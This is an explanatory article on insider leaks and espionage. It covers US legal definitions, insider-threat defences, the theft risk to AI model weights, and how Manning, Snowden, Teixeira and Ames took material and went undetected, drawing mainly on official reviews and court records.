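# Insider leaks and spying in intelligence agencies and technology firms

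## What counts as an insider case, and how do organisations guard against one?

An insider is someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them, whether as an employee, a contractor or a soldier. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI used their access to sell secrets to Moscow. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), used theirs to get classified files published. Engineers at technology firms have copied designs and source code before leaving for a competitor. Because these people already had access, the locks and firewalls that keep strangers out did little to stop them.

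Official American usage is wider. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to the US government's people, facilities, information or systems, and an insider threat as the danger that such a person will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also covers people who used to have access. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, argues that the term now includes machine accounts and AI agents working inside a company. Booth's reason, which also applies to people, is that malice is very hard to tell from a mistake or a hijacked account when someone is using legitimate credentials.

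### Leaking, spying, stealing and losing

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure to the press or the public. The standard example is Manning's disclosure of hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables to the WikiLeaks website. Whistleblowing differs from leaking in that it goes through official channels. The 2011 presidential order that created the American insider threat programmes forbids them to deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Those laws do not protect someone who hands secrets to a newspaper. *Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information for DoD and Industry*, a US defence department training course from the Center for Development of Security Excellence, warns staff that neither the department's whistleblower rules nor the First Amendment will cover them if they disclose classified information unlawfully.

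Espionage means secretly passing protected information to a foreign government. A mole is a spy who works inside an intelligence or counterintelligence agency, as Ames and Hanssen did.

Much of the confusion between leakers and spies arises because American prosecutors charge both under a law called the Espionage Act of 1917. No single US law makes every disclosure of classified information a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). Section 793 of the criminal code sets a maximum of ten years in prison for giving national defence information to anyone not entitled to it. Section 794 covers what the courts call "classic spying", which requires a foreign recipient, and intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum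 penalty is life imprisonment or, in some circumstances, death. For most of the Act's history, prosecutors used it almost entirely against people who dealt with foreign agents, and they began charging many journalists' sources only recently.

A charge under the Act therefore does not show who received the material, and sometimes the recipient is neither a newspaper nor a foreign state. Federal agents arrested Mark Unkenholz in March 2022 on charges of wilfully transmitting and retaining national defence information. A security official quoted by DCMA, the defence department's contract management agency, said this was not an espionage charge because Unkenholz had neither sent the material to a foreign adversary nor made it public.

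Insiders who steal for a rival or for their own company usually take trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that leaves its designs unprotected may have no trade secret in law. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers formulas, designs, processes and computer code, stored in any form. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to guard the secret, but not that it never got out.

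Stealing from a firm and spying for a state can be the same act. US law calls the theft economic espionage when the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, whose appeal supplied the court's three-part test for a trade secret, worked on Boeing projects and was proud of saving the company money, but he also wanted to help China.

People who lose information through carelessness do not mean to disclose it. CISA separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accidents. It treats losing a storage device full of sensitive files as negligence, and mistyping an email address and sending a business document to a competitor as an accident. Carelessness can still be a crime, because section 793 also covers people who lose defence information through gross negligence.

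Leakers get most of the publicity, but spies are more common in court records. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who took US defence department material, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Sixty-three of them passed the material, or tried to pass it, to a foreign person, organisation or government. Three gave it to journalists.

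### The defences, in the order a new employee meets them

**Background investigation and clearance.** A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. The American levels depend on the damage that officials expect from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer specialist, over secrets posted on the chat platform Discord. His background investigation had turned up some negative information, but officials weighed it against the rest of his record and granted him a Top Secret clearance. They did not tell his unit what they had found, according to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information*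 (2023). Initial checks are inherently limited, since for 74 of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues, nothing suggests that they took the job in order to steal.

**Need-to-know and compartments.** A clearance alone does not entitle a person to see classified information. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work. Even a cleared colleague or superior is an unauthorised recipient if their job does not require the document. Agencies restrict the most sensitive material further by placing it in compartments, which are open only to named people who need the material for their work. In Teixeira's unit, technicians needed access to the Top Secret network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. Some staff nonetheless believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read whatever they could find. The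 need-to-know rule is even harder to enforce when staff have administrator rights.

**Limits on copying.** Defence department staff may copy classified papers only on designated copiers and must follow separate rules when carrying papers between sites. In 1985 a Pentagon commission proposed making all briefcases subject to search on the way in and out. The department never adopted this, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon alone each day. Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, took out more than 20,000 pages in a gym bag.

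Regan's method was common. Jaros and colleagues found a record of the method for 45 of the 83 people they studied. Seventeen carried the material out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax. Another ten memorised what they wanted, which no rule about copiers can prevent.

**User activity monitoring.** This means recording and reviewing what individuals do on a computer system. Much of it is plain logging. US agencies log when people sign in, which files they open or delete, what they print and what they download to external devices, as the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) sets out. Systems that hold national security information need closer surveillance as well. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* lists five minimum capabilities:

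- recording keystrokes
- capturing the full content of applications such as email and chat
- capturing the screen
- following a file after someone renames or moves it
- tying all of this to a specific user

Employees know about it: they sign an agreement accepting the monitoring, and a banner on the network repeats the warning.

Logs helped investigators quickly identify Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, but did not stop her from printing a classified intelligence report and carrying it out. In 2017 a news outlet showed the government the report, which it had obtained. The pages looked creased, as if someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An audit found that six people had printed the report, according to the FBI's *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017). Investigators then searched the six people's desk computers and found email contact with the outlet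 only on Winner's, according to the same affidavit as reported in Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017). An FBI agent interviewed her at home on 3 June, about four weeks after the report first circulated inside government.

**Reports by colleagues.** Cleared US staff must take insider threat training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and every year after that. Agencies must also give them a secure electronic way to report concerns. Even so, people often stay silent. After an arrest, colleagues have told investigators that they noticed something odd but did nothing because they thought it too minor, failed to see what it meant, did not want to be a "snitch" or did not know whom to tell. In September 2022 a member of Teixeira's unit saw him reading intelligence and writing on a sticky note. Colleagues confronted him and told him to shred the note,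 but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it, and nobody told the proper security official. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it.

**Exit checks.** When people leave, the organisation takes back their badge and equipment, closes their accounts and reminds them that the duty of secrecy continues for life. In the simplest case, a dismissed engineer's password stops working before the dismissal meeting ends. Timing matters because a grievance can lead someone to take material. For 20 of the 83, a setback at work such as a demotion or a revoked clearance contributed to that decision. Jaros and colleagues recommend that security staff be on hand at dismissals to make sure no physical or computer access remains. Remote work makes this harder because the laptop may be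 in the employee's home. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA's 2026 revision of its guidance covers how remote and hybrid work change an employer's control over access.

### What model weights are

AI developers have to protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By RAND's account, a thief needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can then use the model without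 the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so RAND treats theft as a possible matter of public safety and national security as well as a commercial loss. Copying the weights is easier to notice than copying a memo because the files are large, running to terabytes for the leading models of 2024. RAND nevertheless counted at least one case in which one of the best models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. Theft is not a concern for models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

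### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders learn about insider cases from official reviews, damage assessments, court files and company statements. Each has an author with something at stake.

Inspectors general investigate their own departments. Because they can interview staff and read internal records, their reports usually give the best day-by-day account of what went wrong, but they also tend to focus on one person. The Air Force's inspector general, writing while the criminal case was still open, called Teixeira's alleged actions the "primary cause" of the disclosures. The same investigators also found that night crews worked without adequate supervision, that no controls monitored printing, and that commanders had not been vigilant. Teixeira's choices may explain why there was a leak, but not why it went on for about a year, and the unit's faults are the part another organisation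 could fix.

After a serious loss, an agency also estimates what its adversaries learned and how much harm that will do. These damage assessments often stay classified, so the public hears the conclusion without the reasoning. Officials can be confident about harm before they have measured it. The defence department's trainers told staff that the full repercussions of Manning's leaks were not yet known, then immediately said that the impacts of unauthorised disclosure are serious. Both statements may be true, but their course includes little evidence from Manning's case for the second.

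Court records are useful because defendants can contest them. Prosecutors stress harm, but they do not have to prove that it occurred. Under the Espionage Act, they need only show that a disclosure could have damaged the United States or been useful to a foreign government. A conviction is therefore good evidence that someone took and passed on the material, but weak evidence of the damage. Charging papers such as the Winner affidavit give only the government's account, which no jury weighed in her case because she pleaded guilty in 2018.

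Firms disclose little about their security. RAND accepts that AI companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and it relied heavily on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. A company that goes to court over a trade secret has a reason to praise its safeguards, because the law protects the secret only if the company took reasonable measures to keep it.

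Any statistic drawn from these sources is skewed because none of them includes people who were never caught. The 83 cases also leave out Snowden, who had been charged but not convicted. Public sources showed how the material got out in only slightly more than half of the cases studied.

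## How did Manning, Snowden and Teixeira copy so much?

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held junior or support posts, and none of them had to break into a network. Manning analysed reports for an army brigade in Iraq. Snowden, a contractor, looked after computers for the NSA in Hawaii, and Teixeira did similar work at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. All three used networks that agencies had built to share information widely, so they could read far more than their jobs required. Anyone who could read a file on these networks could usually find a way to copy it.

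### Manning, 2009 to 2010

Manning combined reports from many sources into maps, charts and forecasts for the commanders of her brigade in eastern Baghdad. She told her court-martial in February 2013 that she looked "anywhere and everywhere" for information, as the army expected of an analyst. The journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013) transcribed the statement in the courtroom, in *Transcript*. Manning had unlimited access to two databases of military reports, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan, which thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors also used. Much of what she later leaked from them was "significant activity" reports, short records of events such as a bomb attack or a firefight. Newspapers called them the war logs.

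Manning first copied the logs as a backup, because the network in the field was slow, the laptops kept crashing, and her training had taught her to keep spare copies of her work. In late December 2009 and early January 2010 she exported both sets of reports, a month's worth at a time, while she did other tasks. Each set took about a week. She compressed them with a free program that she had downloaded on an unclassified network and carried across on a disc. Both sets then fitted on one rewritable disc, which she labelled and kept in the open, where colleagues could use it when the network failed.

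Manning gave this account while pleading guilty to lesser charges, so she had a reason to make the copying sound routine, but other evidence about her unit also suggests that it was. Analysts there regularly loaded music, films and games from Iraqi street markets onto the secret network, according to court documents described in eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*. Because people often brought in films on discs, one more disc in a soldier's pocket did not stand out. Manning carried hers to her quarters, copied the files to her own laptop and sent them to WikiLeaks while on leave in the United States.

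Manning could read the State Department's cables because the government changed its policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Official inquiries blamed agencies for keeping information from one another, and the government responded by sharing much more of it. In 2003 it launched a programme called Horizontal Fusion, which became the Net-Centric Diplomacy database in 2006, as Courthouse News reported from Manning's trial. The database was meant to give soldiers diplomatic reporting over SIPRNet, the military's network for material up to Secret. Anyone with a SIPRNet account could open it without a further password or permission, so the department had in effect stopped deciding who needed to know what its embassies wrote.

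Manning started with a single cable from Reykjavik, which had nothing to do with Baghdad. Prosecutors dated that disclosure to between 15 and 18 February 2010 and the start of the bulk copying to 28 March or later, according to *A Narrative Chronology of Bradley Manning's Alleged Leaks*, on the national security blog emptywheel. She copied the cables in bulk with wget, a free program that automatically downloads a long list of pages. An army investigator testified that wget was not standard on military computers, but nothing stopped her from running it. WikiLeaks eventually published about 250,000 cables, along with about 390,000 reports from Iraq and more than 75,000 from Afghanistan. In late 2010 the State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet.

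In May 2010, Manning told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she knew only through online chat, what she had done. Lamo told the authorities, and the army arrested her in Iraq later that month. It also disciplined 15 other people. WikiLeaks had been publishing her material since February, but no alarm or audit had exposed her. After the arrest, investigators could reconstruct much of the copying from computer records that had existed for months without anybody looking at them.

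Manning's lawyers later argued that she had not broken a federal computer crime law against exceeding authorised access, because she was entitled to view every document and wget only made the downloading faster. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2018, according to the Courage Foundation, which supports people prosecuted for leaks. The argument failed as a defence, but it describes the security problem accurately, since the network never blocked her from downloading a cable.

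### Snowden, 2012 to 2013

Most of what the public knows about Snowden's methods comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the committee published in declassified form that December. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA co-workers and supervisors, to avoid disturbing a possible prosecution. The committee acknowledged that they spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The passages on dates and methods rest largely on NSA documents and forensic work, so they deserve more trust than the passages on his character, which rely on these third-hand accounts.

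From the end of March 2012, Snowden worked for the computer company Dell as a system administrator at the NSA's Hawaii centre. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began mass downloading on 12 July 2012. His early methods did not require advanced skill. He used wget, as Manning had, and a similar tool called DownThemAll!. Both were available on the NSA's classified networks because administrators had legitimate uses for them. Where internal web pages had consecutive numbers, he wrote a short script to collect them in order.

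Snowden then used his administrator rights to search co-workers' personal network drives and copied whatever interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people who were deciding on a job he had applied for, and he searched those for hiring files. The committee also found that he asked several colleagues for their security credentials and used them to open material he could not otherwise access. One of those colleagues lost a clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied tricking anyone out of a password.

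Snowden stored the copied files on his own network drive. In 2012 another administrator noticed that the drive was much fuller than most and asked what he was doing. Snowden said he was downloading software patches, which was plausible for an administrator. The NSA's automatic alerts missed the copying because they looked for abnormal traffic, and large transfers were normal for someone in his job.

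Getting the files off the network was harder. The NSA logged everything that users did on its ordinary desktop computers, and security staff would receive an alert if Snowden tried to remove data. In late August 2012 he asked for a "thin-on-thick" workstation, a full desktop computer that staff used only to run a virtual one hosted on a server. NSA Hawaii was full of these machines, so he needed no special approval. He moved files onto removable media through a security gap in them that the NSA apparently did not know about. The committee blacked out the exact steps.

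In late March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst in the NSA's cyber defence centre. The job gave him access to more documents, and he told the *South China Morning Post* that June that he had accepted it for that reason. He later took many of those documents. His new desk had no thin-on-thick machine, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours to copy files, though he no longer had any work there. Checking building entries against job assignments might have caught him.

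Snowden's copying ended because he left. On 15 May he told his supervisor he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and on 19 May he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, the first working day after the leave ran out. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day Glenn Greenwald published the first story based on the documents. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June.

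The committee wrote that fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take: automatically detecting tools such as wget, disabling drives on the computers of staff who didn't need them, and requiring a second person to approve transfers to removable media. The NSA has had trouble applying such controls to its administrators.

### What does the figure of 1.5 million documents count?

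The committee said that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a Top Secret network that intelligence agencies share. The figure excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an army message system. It is the intelligence agencies' assessment of what he took, not of what he gave to journalists. By August 2016, news organisations had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the total, or fewer than about 1,500 documents.

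Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, called the number "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report* (2016) and argued that the committee was counting documents Snowden may only have had access to. Snowden wrote that the number came from HEARTBEAT, a program for which he had downloaded documents with his managers' permission. He has offered no public proof, and the surviving public text of the review neither confirms nor refutes his account.

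The better evidence against the figure of 1.5 million documents comes from officials who had no sympathy for Snowden. Barton Gellman, who reported on the documents for *The Washington Post*, collected their remarks in a commentary for The Century Foundation. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Even the committee called the figure an estimate in its own press release. The figure is best read as an upper limit on what Snowden collected, and it does not show how much any foreign government received. The defence department nonetheless reviewed all the documents to establish the worst case.

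An organisation that cannot tell what was taken from its network has to assume that everything was, which is itself expensive. The committee expected the government to spend billions of dollars on limiting the damage.

### Teixeira, 2022 to 2023

Teixeira's maintenance job gave him an account on JWICS, one of the two networks Snowden's documents came from. His superiors encouraged him and the other technicians in his squadron to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General judged this "know your why" effort improper. The effort exposed technicians to more secret material than they needed and made it awkward to ask why one of them was reading intelligence.

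Teixeira needed no software to copy secrets. The FBI believes he began posting them to a Discord chat group in February 2022, at first as paragraphs he had typed out from what he read. He reportedly worried that somebody would see him transcribing at work, so he began taking documents home to photograph, and from about January 2023 he posted the pictures. On night shifts, three people had the secure facility to themselves. Their main duties were to watch the heating and ventilation and answer the telephones, and one of them could be alone for hours with an unmonitored printer.

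Colleagues noticed him four times in about six months:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor, who put nothing in writing.
- On 15 September came the episode of the sticky note, after which his supervisors told him to stop researching matters he had no need to know.
- On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others, using what seemed to be secret information. He said it was also available from open sources, which his superiors did not believe. They ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
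- On 30 January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence yet again.

After the fourth incident, the squadron's leaders discussed the matter and gave security officials a greatly softened version of it, without the written memos. The investigators concluded that three people in the unit knew they had a duty to report what they had seen but chose not to, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of them had come forward, the leak could have ended several months earlier. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the investigators found no evidence that supervisors knew Teixeira was passing secrets on. The supervisors knew only that he kept reading things he should not, and they treated it as a discipline problem.

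The leak ended because the pictures spread in early April 2023 from Teixeira's small group to larger public sites, where journalists and officials saw them. The FBI traced him through a group member and Discord's account records, and arrested him on 13 April. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and that November a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

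### Why did a decade of reforms not stop Teixeira?

By the time Teixeira enlisted in 2019, the government had been making reforms to prevent insider leaks for eight years. The presidential order of 2011 set up insider threat programmes after Manning's leak. After Snowden's, Congress and the NSA concentrated on administrators, removable media and more frequent vetting. The Air Force had a Counter-Insider Threat Hub, whose staff combine computer monitoring with personnel, medical, legal and police information to spot people who may be a danger.

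The hub's staff depended on other people to tell them where to look. A worried airman was supposed to inform the wing's information protection office, which would inform a liaison officer at the major command, who would file a report with the hub. In Teixeira's case this process failed at the first step, and nobody sent an accurate report. The staff could also have searched for anomalies themselves, and the investigators thought that combining early reports with such searches would have made full use of the hub.

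Physical security on the base was also much as it might have been in 2010. After Snowden, reformers worried about thumb drives and administrators' rights at the NSA, but Teixeira used a printer on Cape Cod. Both places were connected to JWICS, and a document on that network is only as safe as the least secure building with a terminal. On Teixeira's base, people let others follow them through secure doors, left terminals unlocked and did not always wear badges. Of the 199 members whom inspectors consulted, 80 per cent thought their security training was ineffective.

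Part of the reason was the old need-to-know rule, which suits paper better than networks. Under a 1995 executive order, someone who holds classified information decides whether another person requires it. That works when a clerk has to unlock a safe and hand over a file. On a shared network, people can open documents themselves, and nobody may ever decide whether they need them. The inspector general called this approach insufficient and noted that only some security standards also forbid people to seek out material they do not need. Manning's access to the Reykjavik cable had raised the same problem thirteen years earlier.

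The reforms may still have limited how much Teixeira took. He typed out paragraphs and photographed pages, and took far less than Manning or Snowden. Controls on copying may have made a bulk download too difficult or too risky. It is at least as likely that he never wanted one, since he needed only a few striking documents to show off to a chat group. The inspector general's findings do not establish which explanation is right, but they do show that a limit on bulk copying would not have been enough, because a few pages about a current war can do serious harm.

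### Were Manning and Snowden whistleblowers?

Manning and Snowden were not whistleblowers under American law, because they gave classified documents to outsiders instead of using official channels. Their defenders answer that those channels could not have worked, and that the public had a right to know what the documents revealed.

Manning told the court that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars. She said she had also once raised a concern with her superiors, after learning that Iraqi police had detained people for printing criticism of the government, and they told her to drop it. She argued that reports like those in the war logs usually lose their sensitivity within 48 to 72 hours, once the unit has moved on or the army has announced the event. That may be true of many of the logs, but it does not apply to the cables, and nobody could have read hundreds of thousands of documents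 closely enough to know that releasing them was safe.

In 2013, a military judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her under the Espionage Act and on other counts, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted most of the sentence in January 2017. An army appeals court upheld the conviction and the original sentence in 2018 (The Washington Times, 2018). Her lawyers then petitioned a higher military court to find the relevant section of the Espionage Act unconstitutional. The Knight Institute's *Supplement to Pet. for Grant of Review, United States v. Manning* (2018) reproduces the petition.

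The House Intelligence Committee made a longer case against Snowden. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about the legality or morality of surveillance with any official, although he claimed to have told more than ten. He did write to an NSA lawyer in April 2013, but to ask whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. The committee pointed out that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to Americans' privacy, and that he fled to Hong Kong and then Russia instead of facing trial. Adam Schiff, its senior Democrat, said in a committee press release that people who practise civil disobedience "are willing to stay and face the consequences".

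The House Intelligence Committee's explanation of Snowden's motive is weaker. It connected the downloads to a reprimand he received in June 2012 after an email argument about a software update, but only the timing links them. The committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the two events two weeks apart, while the dates in the full review put them nearly three weeks apart. The full review also records that a colleague from an earlier posting remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, which suggests that his objections predated the argument. Snowden has said that his breaking point came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified falsely to Congress about whether the NSA collected data on Americans. That testimony cannot have started the downloads, which had begun eight months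 earlier.

Gellman reviewed the committee's six examples of Snowden's dishonesty and called four of them plainly false. He was not a neutral judge, because he was one of four journalists who received documents from Snowden and was writing a book about him, as he told his readers. But he had evidence against the committee's claim that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. He had seen the official test record and gave the diploma's number, while the committee produced no record. When the full review came out three months later, a footnote conceded that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen such records, but the accusation in the summary was unchanged.

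How well the official channels would have protected Snowden is less clear. The committee argued that a 1998 law let contractors bring complaints to Congress and that a defence department regulation shielded them from retaliation, but it admitted that the law does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, had called the protections for contractors "complicated" in 2015. Patrick Eddington, a critic whom emptywheel quoted, said that in 2012 the same committee had blocked an attempt to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors. A contractor who read the rules carefully in 2012 would have had good reason to doubt them, but that does not explain why Snowden did not approach Congress, where he could have complained anonymously.

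Snowden's defenders reply that he was trying to reach Ecuador and got stuck in Moscow when the United States revoked his passport. He has said that he would return for trial if he could argue that he acted in the public interest, a defense the Espionage Act does not allow, according to The Intercept. The committee also cited a Russian politician who said that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow, but the politician had begun that remark with "I think". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, did not believe that Snowden worked for Russia or China.

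Two courts later ruled that one of the programmes Snowden exposed was unlawful. His first disclosure was that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under section 215 of a law passed after the 2001 attacks. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not authorise this. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month with the USA Freedom Act, which required the government to ask phone companies for specific records instead. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit also held that the programme had broken the law, and said it may well have been unconstitutional. An internal complaint might not have led to any of this, because the executive branch, the congressional committees and a secret surveillance court all knew of the programme and had let it continue.

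The rulings do not cover the rest of what Snowden took. He also disclosed PRISM, which collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress debated that power at length and renewed it in 2018 and 2024.

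## Why were Ames, Hanssen and Montes not caught sooner?

Aldrich Ames spied inside the CIA for almost nine years, Ana Montes inside the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for 16, and Robert Hanssen inside the FBI over more than 20, with long breaks. Foreign intelligence services keep quiet about what their spies bring them, so an agency with a mole may notice only that its operations are going wrong, which can happen for many reasons. By contrast, the documents that Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took appeared in public, so officials at least knew there had been a leak.

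Official reviewers examined each case after the arrest and could question the spies, who had agreed to cooperate as part of their plea deals. The public knows more about the Ames case than about the other two. The public account of Hanssen is a 31-page summary of a secret 674-page report, and censors blacked out much of the Montes review. Readers should treat what the three said about their motives with some caution, because nobody else could check it.

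### Ames, 1985 to 1994

In 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of a counterintelligence branch for its Soviet operations. He checked whether the Soviet officials who secretly worked for the agency were genuine and safe, so he could identify almost all of them. His managers also let him meet Soviet diplomats in Washington to judge whether the CIA might recruit them, which gave him an innocent reason to visit the Soviet embassy. By early 1985 a divorce had left him short of money.

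On 16 April 1985 Ames left an envelope at the Soviet embassy for its senior officer from the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service. It contained details of two or three cases, a page from a CIA staff directory with his name marked, and a request for $50,000, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). On 17 May he received the money from Sergey Chuvakhin, a diplomat whom the CIA thought Ames was assessing for recruitment.

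On 13 June Ames gave Chuvakhin, unprompted, documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He later said he did it partly to protect himself, since sources inside the KGB were most likely to tell the CIA about him. He had carried the five to seven pounds of papers out of headquarters in plastic bags. The CIA had tried random checks at its exits in the late 1970s but dropped them because they inconvenienced staff.

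The first sign that sources were being lost came in May 1985, when Moscow suddenly recalled one. By January 1986 the CIA had learned of the arrest of three more sources, all among its best, whom the Soviets later executed. By the autumn of 1986 as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had failed or run into trouble.

CIA officers had several explanations for the losses that did not require a traitor still inside the agency. The most convincing was betrayal by Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained for a posting in Moscow and then dismissed in 1983. In August 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, described a former CIA employee who was working for the Soviets. The CIA identified this employee as Howard, who fled the country in September. (Ames was one of the three officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything that Yurchenko revealed.) Howard had betrayed CIA operations,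 which explained some of the losses, but a CIA analysis found that he had known nothing about the three executed men.

The CIA also tested whether the KGB was intercepting its messages, and saw no reaction. A senior official reviewed the failed cases for the director, William Casey, and found a separate problem in each. In December 1986, Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the Moscow embassy, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. Another guard said that Lonetree had let the KGB into the building, where its officers might have read CIA files. The second guard retracted this claim, but CIA staff were not convinced until August 1987 that it was false.

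Reviewing the cases one at a time was a mistake. Almost any secret operation contains some slip that could have exposed it, so a reviewer who looks for a local cause will usually find one. Counting how many losses Howard could explain gave a clearer answer. By July 1988, CIA staff had worked out that the KGB had learned of 16 recruited sources in 1985 and 1986. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six. Even then, officials did not decide whether a person or a technical breach had exposed those six.

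The KGB promoted the other explanations. It spread word among its own officers that Howard was to blame, and it made a source who was already under arrest contact an American as if nothing had happened. In June 1988 one of its officers told the CIA that five of the cases had failed through careless work, and analysts spent time on this story over the next two years. By late 1986 CIA staff had noticed the KGB behaving strangely, but they did not conclude that it was protecting somebody. They also believed that the KGB would never arrest so many sources at once, since that would point to a mole. KGB officers saw the same danger. They told Ames that they regretted arresting so many at once, but that Soviet political leaders had felt they had little choice.

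Few people were looking for a mole. In October 1986 the CIA set up a task force of four, two of them retired officers, which searched for common features in the lost cases but did not draw up a formal list of suspects. Managers kept it small to avoid alerting a mole. By 1988 a single investigator was handling the inquiries into individuals, and spent a year on an officer in the Soviet division who was living beyond a government salary. The officer's extra money came from a spouse's inheritance. Some officials also thought the losses had stopped, because new sources seemed to be surviving after the division restricted access to their cases in January 1986.

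Ames spent three years in Rome, where colleagues talked openly about his spending. He came home in 1989 and paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He began wearing tailored suits and had his teeth capped, according to WRVO's *Remembering Sandra Grimes, mole hunter* (2025). He told people the money came from the family of his Colombian wife, Rosario. Between April 1985 and November 1993, he took home $336,164 in salary and spent at least $1,397,300.

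Diana Worthen, a colleague of Ames, had become friends with him and his wife, Rosario, in Mexico City. Rosario told her that they had paid the full asking price for their house without bargaining, according to Good Morning America. In November 1989 the CIA's counterintelligence staff received a report from a colleague of Ames who knew about the losses of 1985, that Ames could have caused them, and that Rosario's family was not rich. This was the first information to point directly at Ames, and it came more than four years after he started spying.

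The inquiry that followed kept stopping. In January 1990 the Treasury reported that Ames had deposited $13,000 in cash in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and had exchanged Italian lira for $22,107. That month the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. More urgent leads followed, including newly opened East German files in Berlin and a defector's story about a CIA officer recruited in the 1970s, which staff eventually judged unreliable. A credit union's records showed that Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was well known and financially stable. Ames had also passed a polygraph that April, and in the autumn the CIA put the inquiry on hold.

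Investigators had recently pursued another free-spending officer and found nothing wrong, because the money was inherited from a rich relative. That may have made it easier to believe that Ames's money came from his wife Rosario's family.

### How the bank deposits gave Ames away

In 1991 the FBI joined the CIA's mole hunters, who began to look for a suspect as well as the cause of the lost cases. They listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the cases and chose 29, including Ames, for closer scrutiny. In spring 1992 they decided to resolve their questions about Ames's money, and the CIA used a financial privacy law to request records from his banks and credit card companies.

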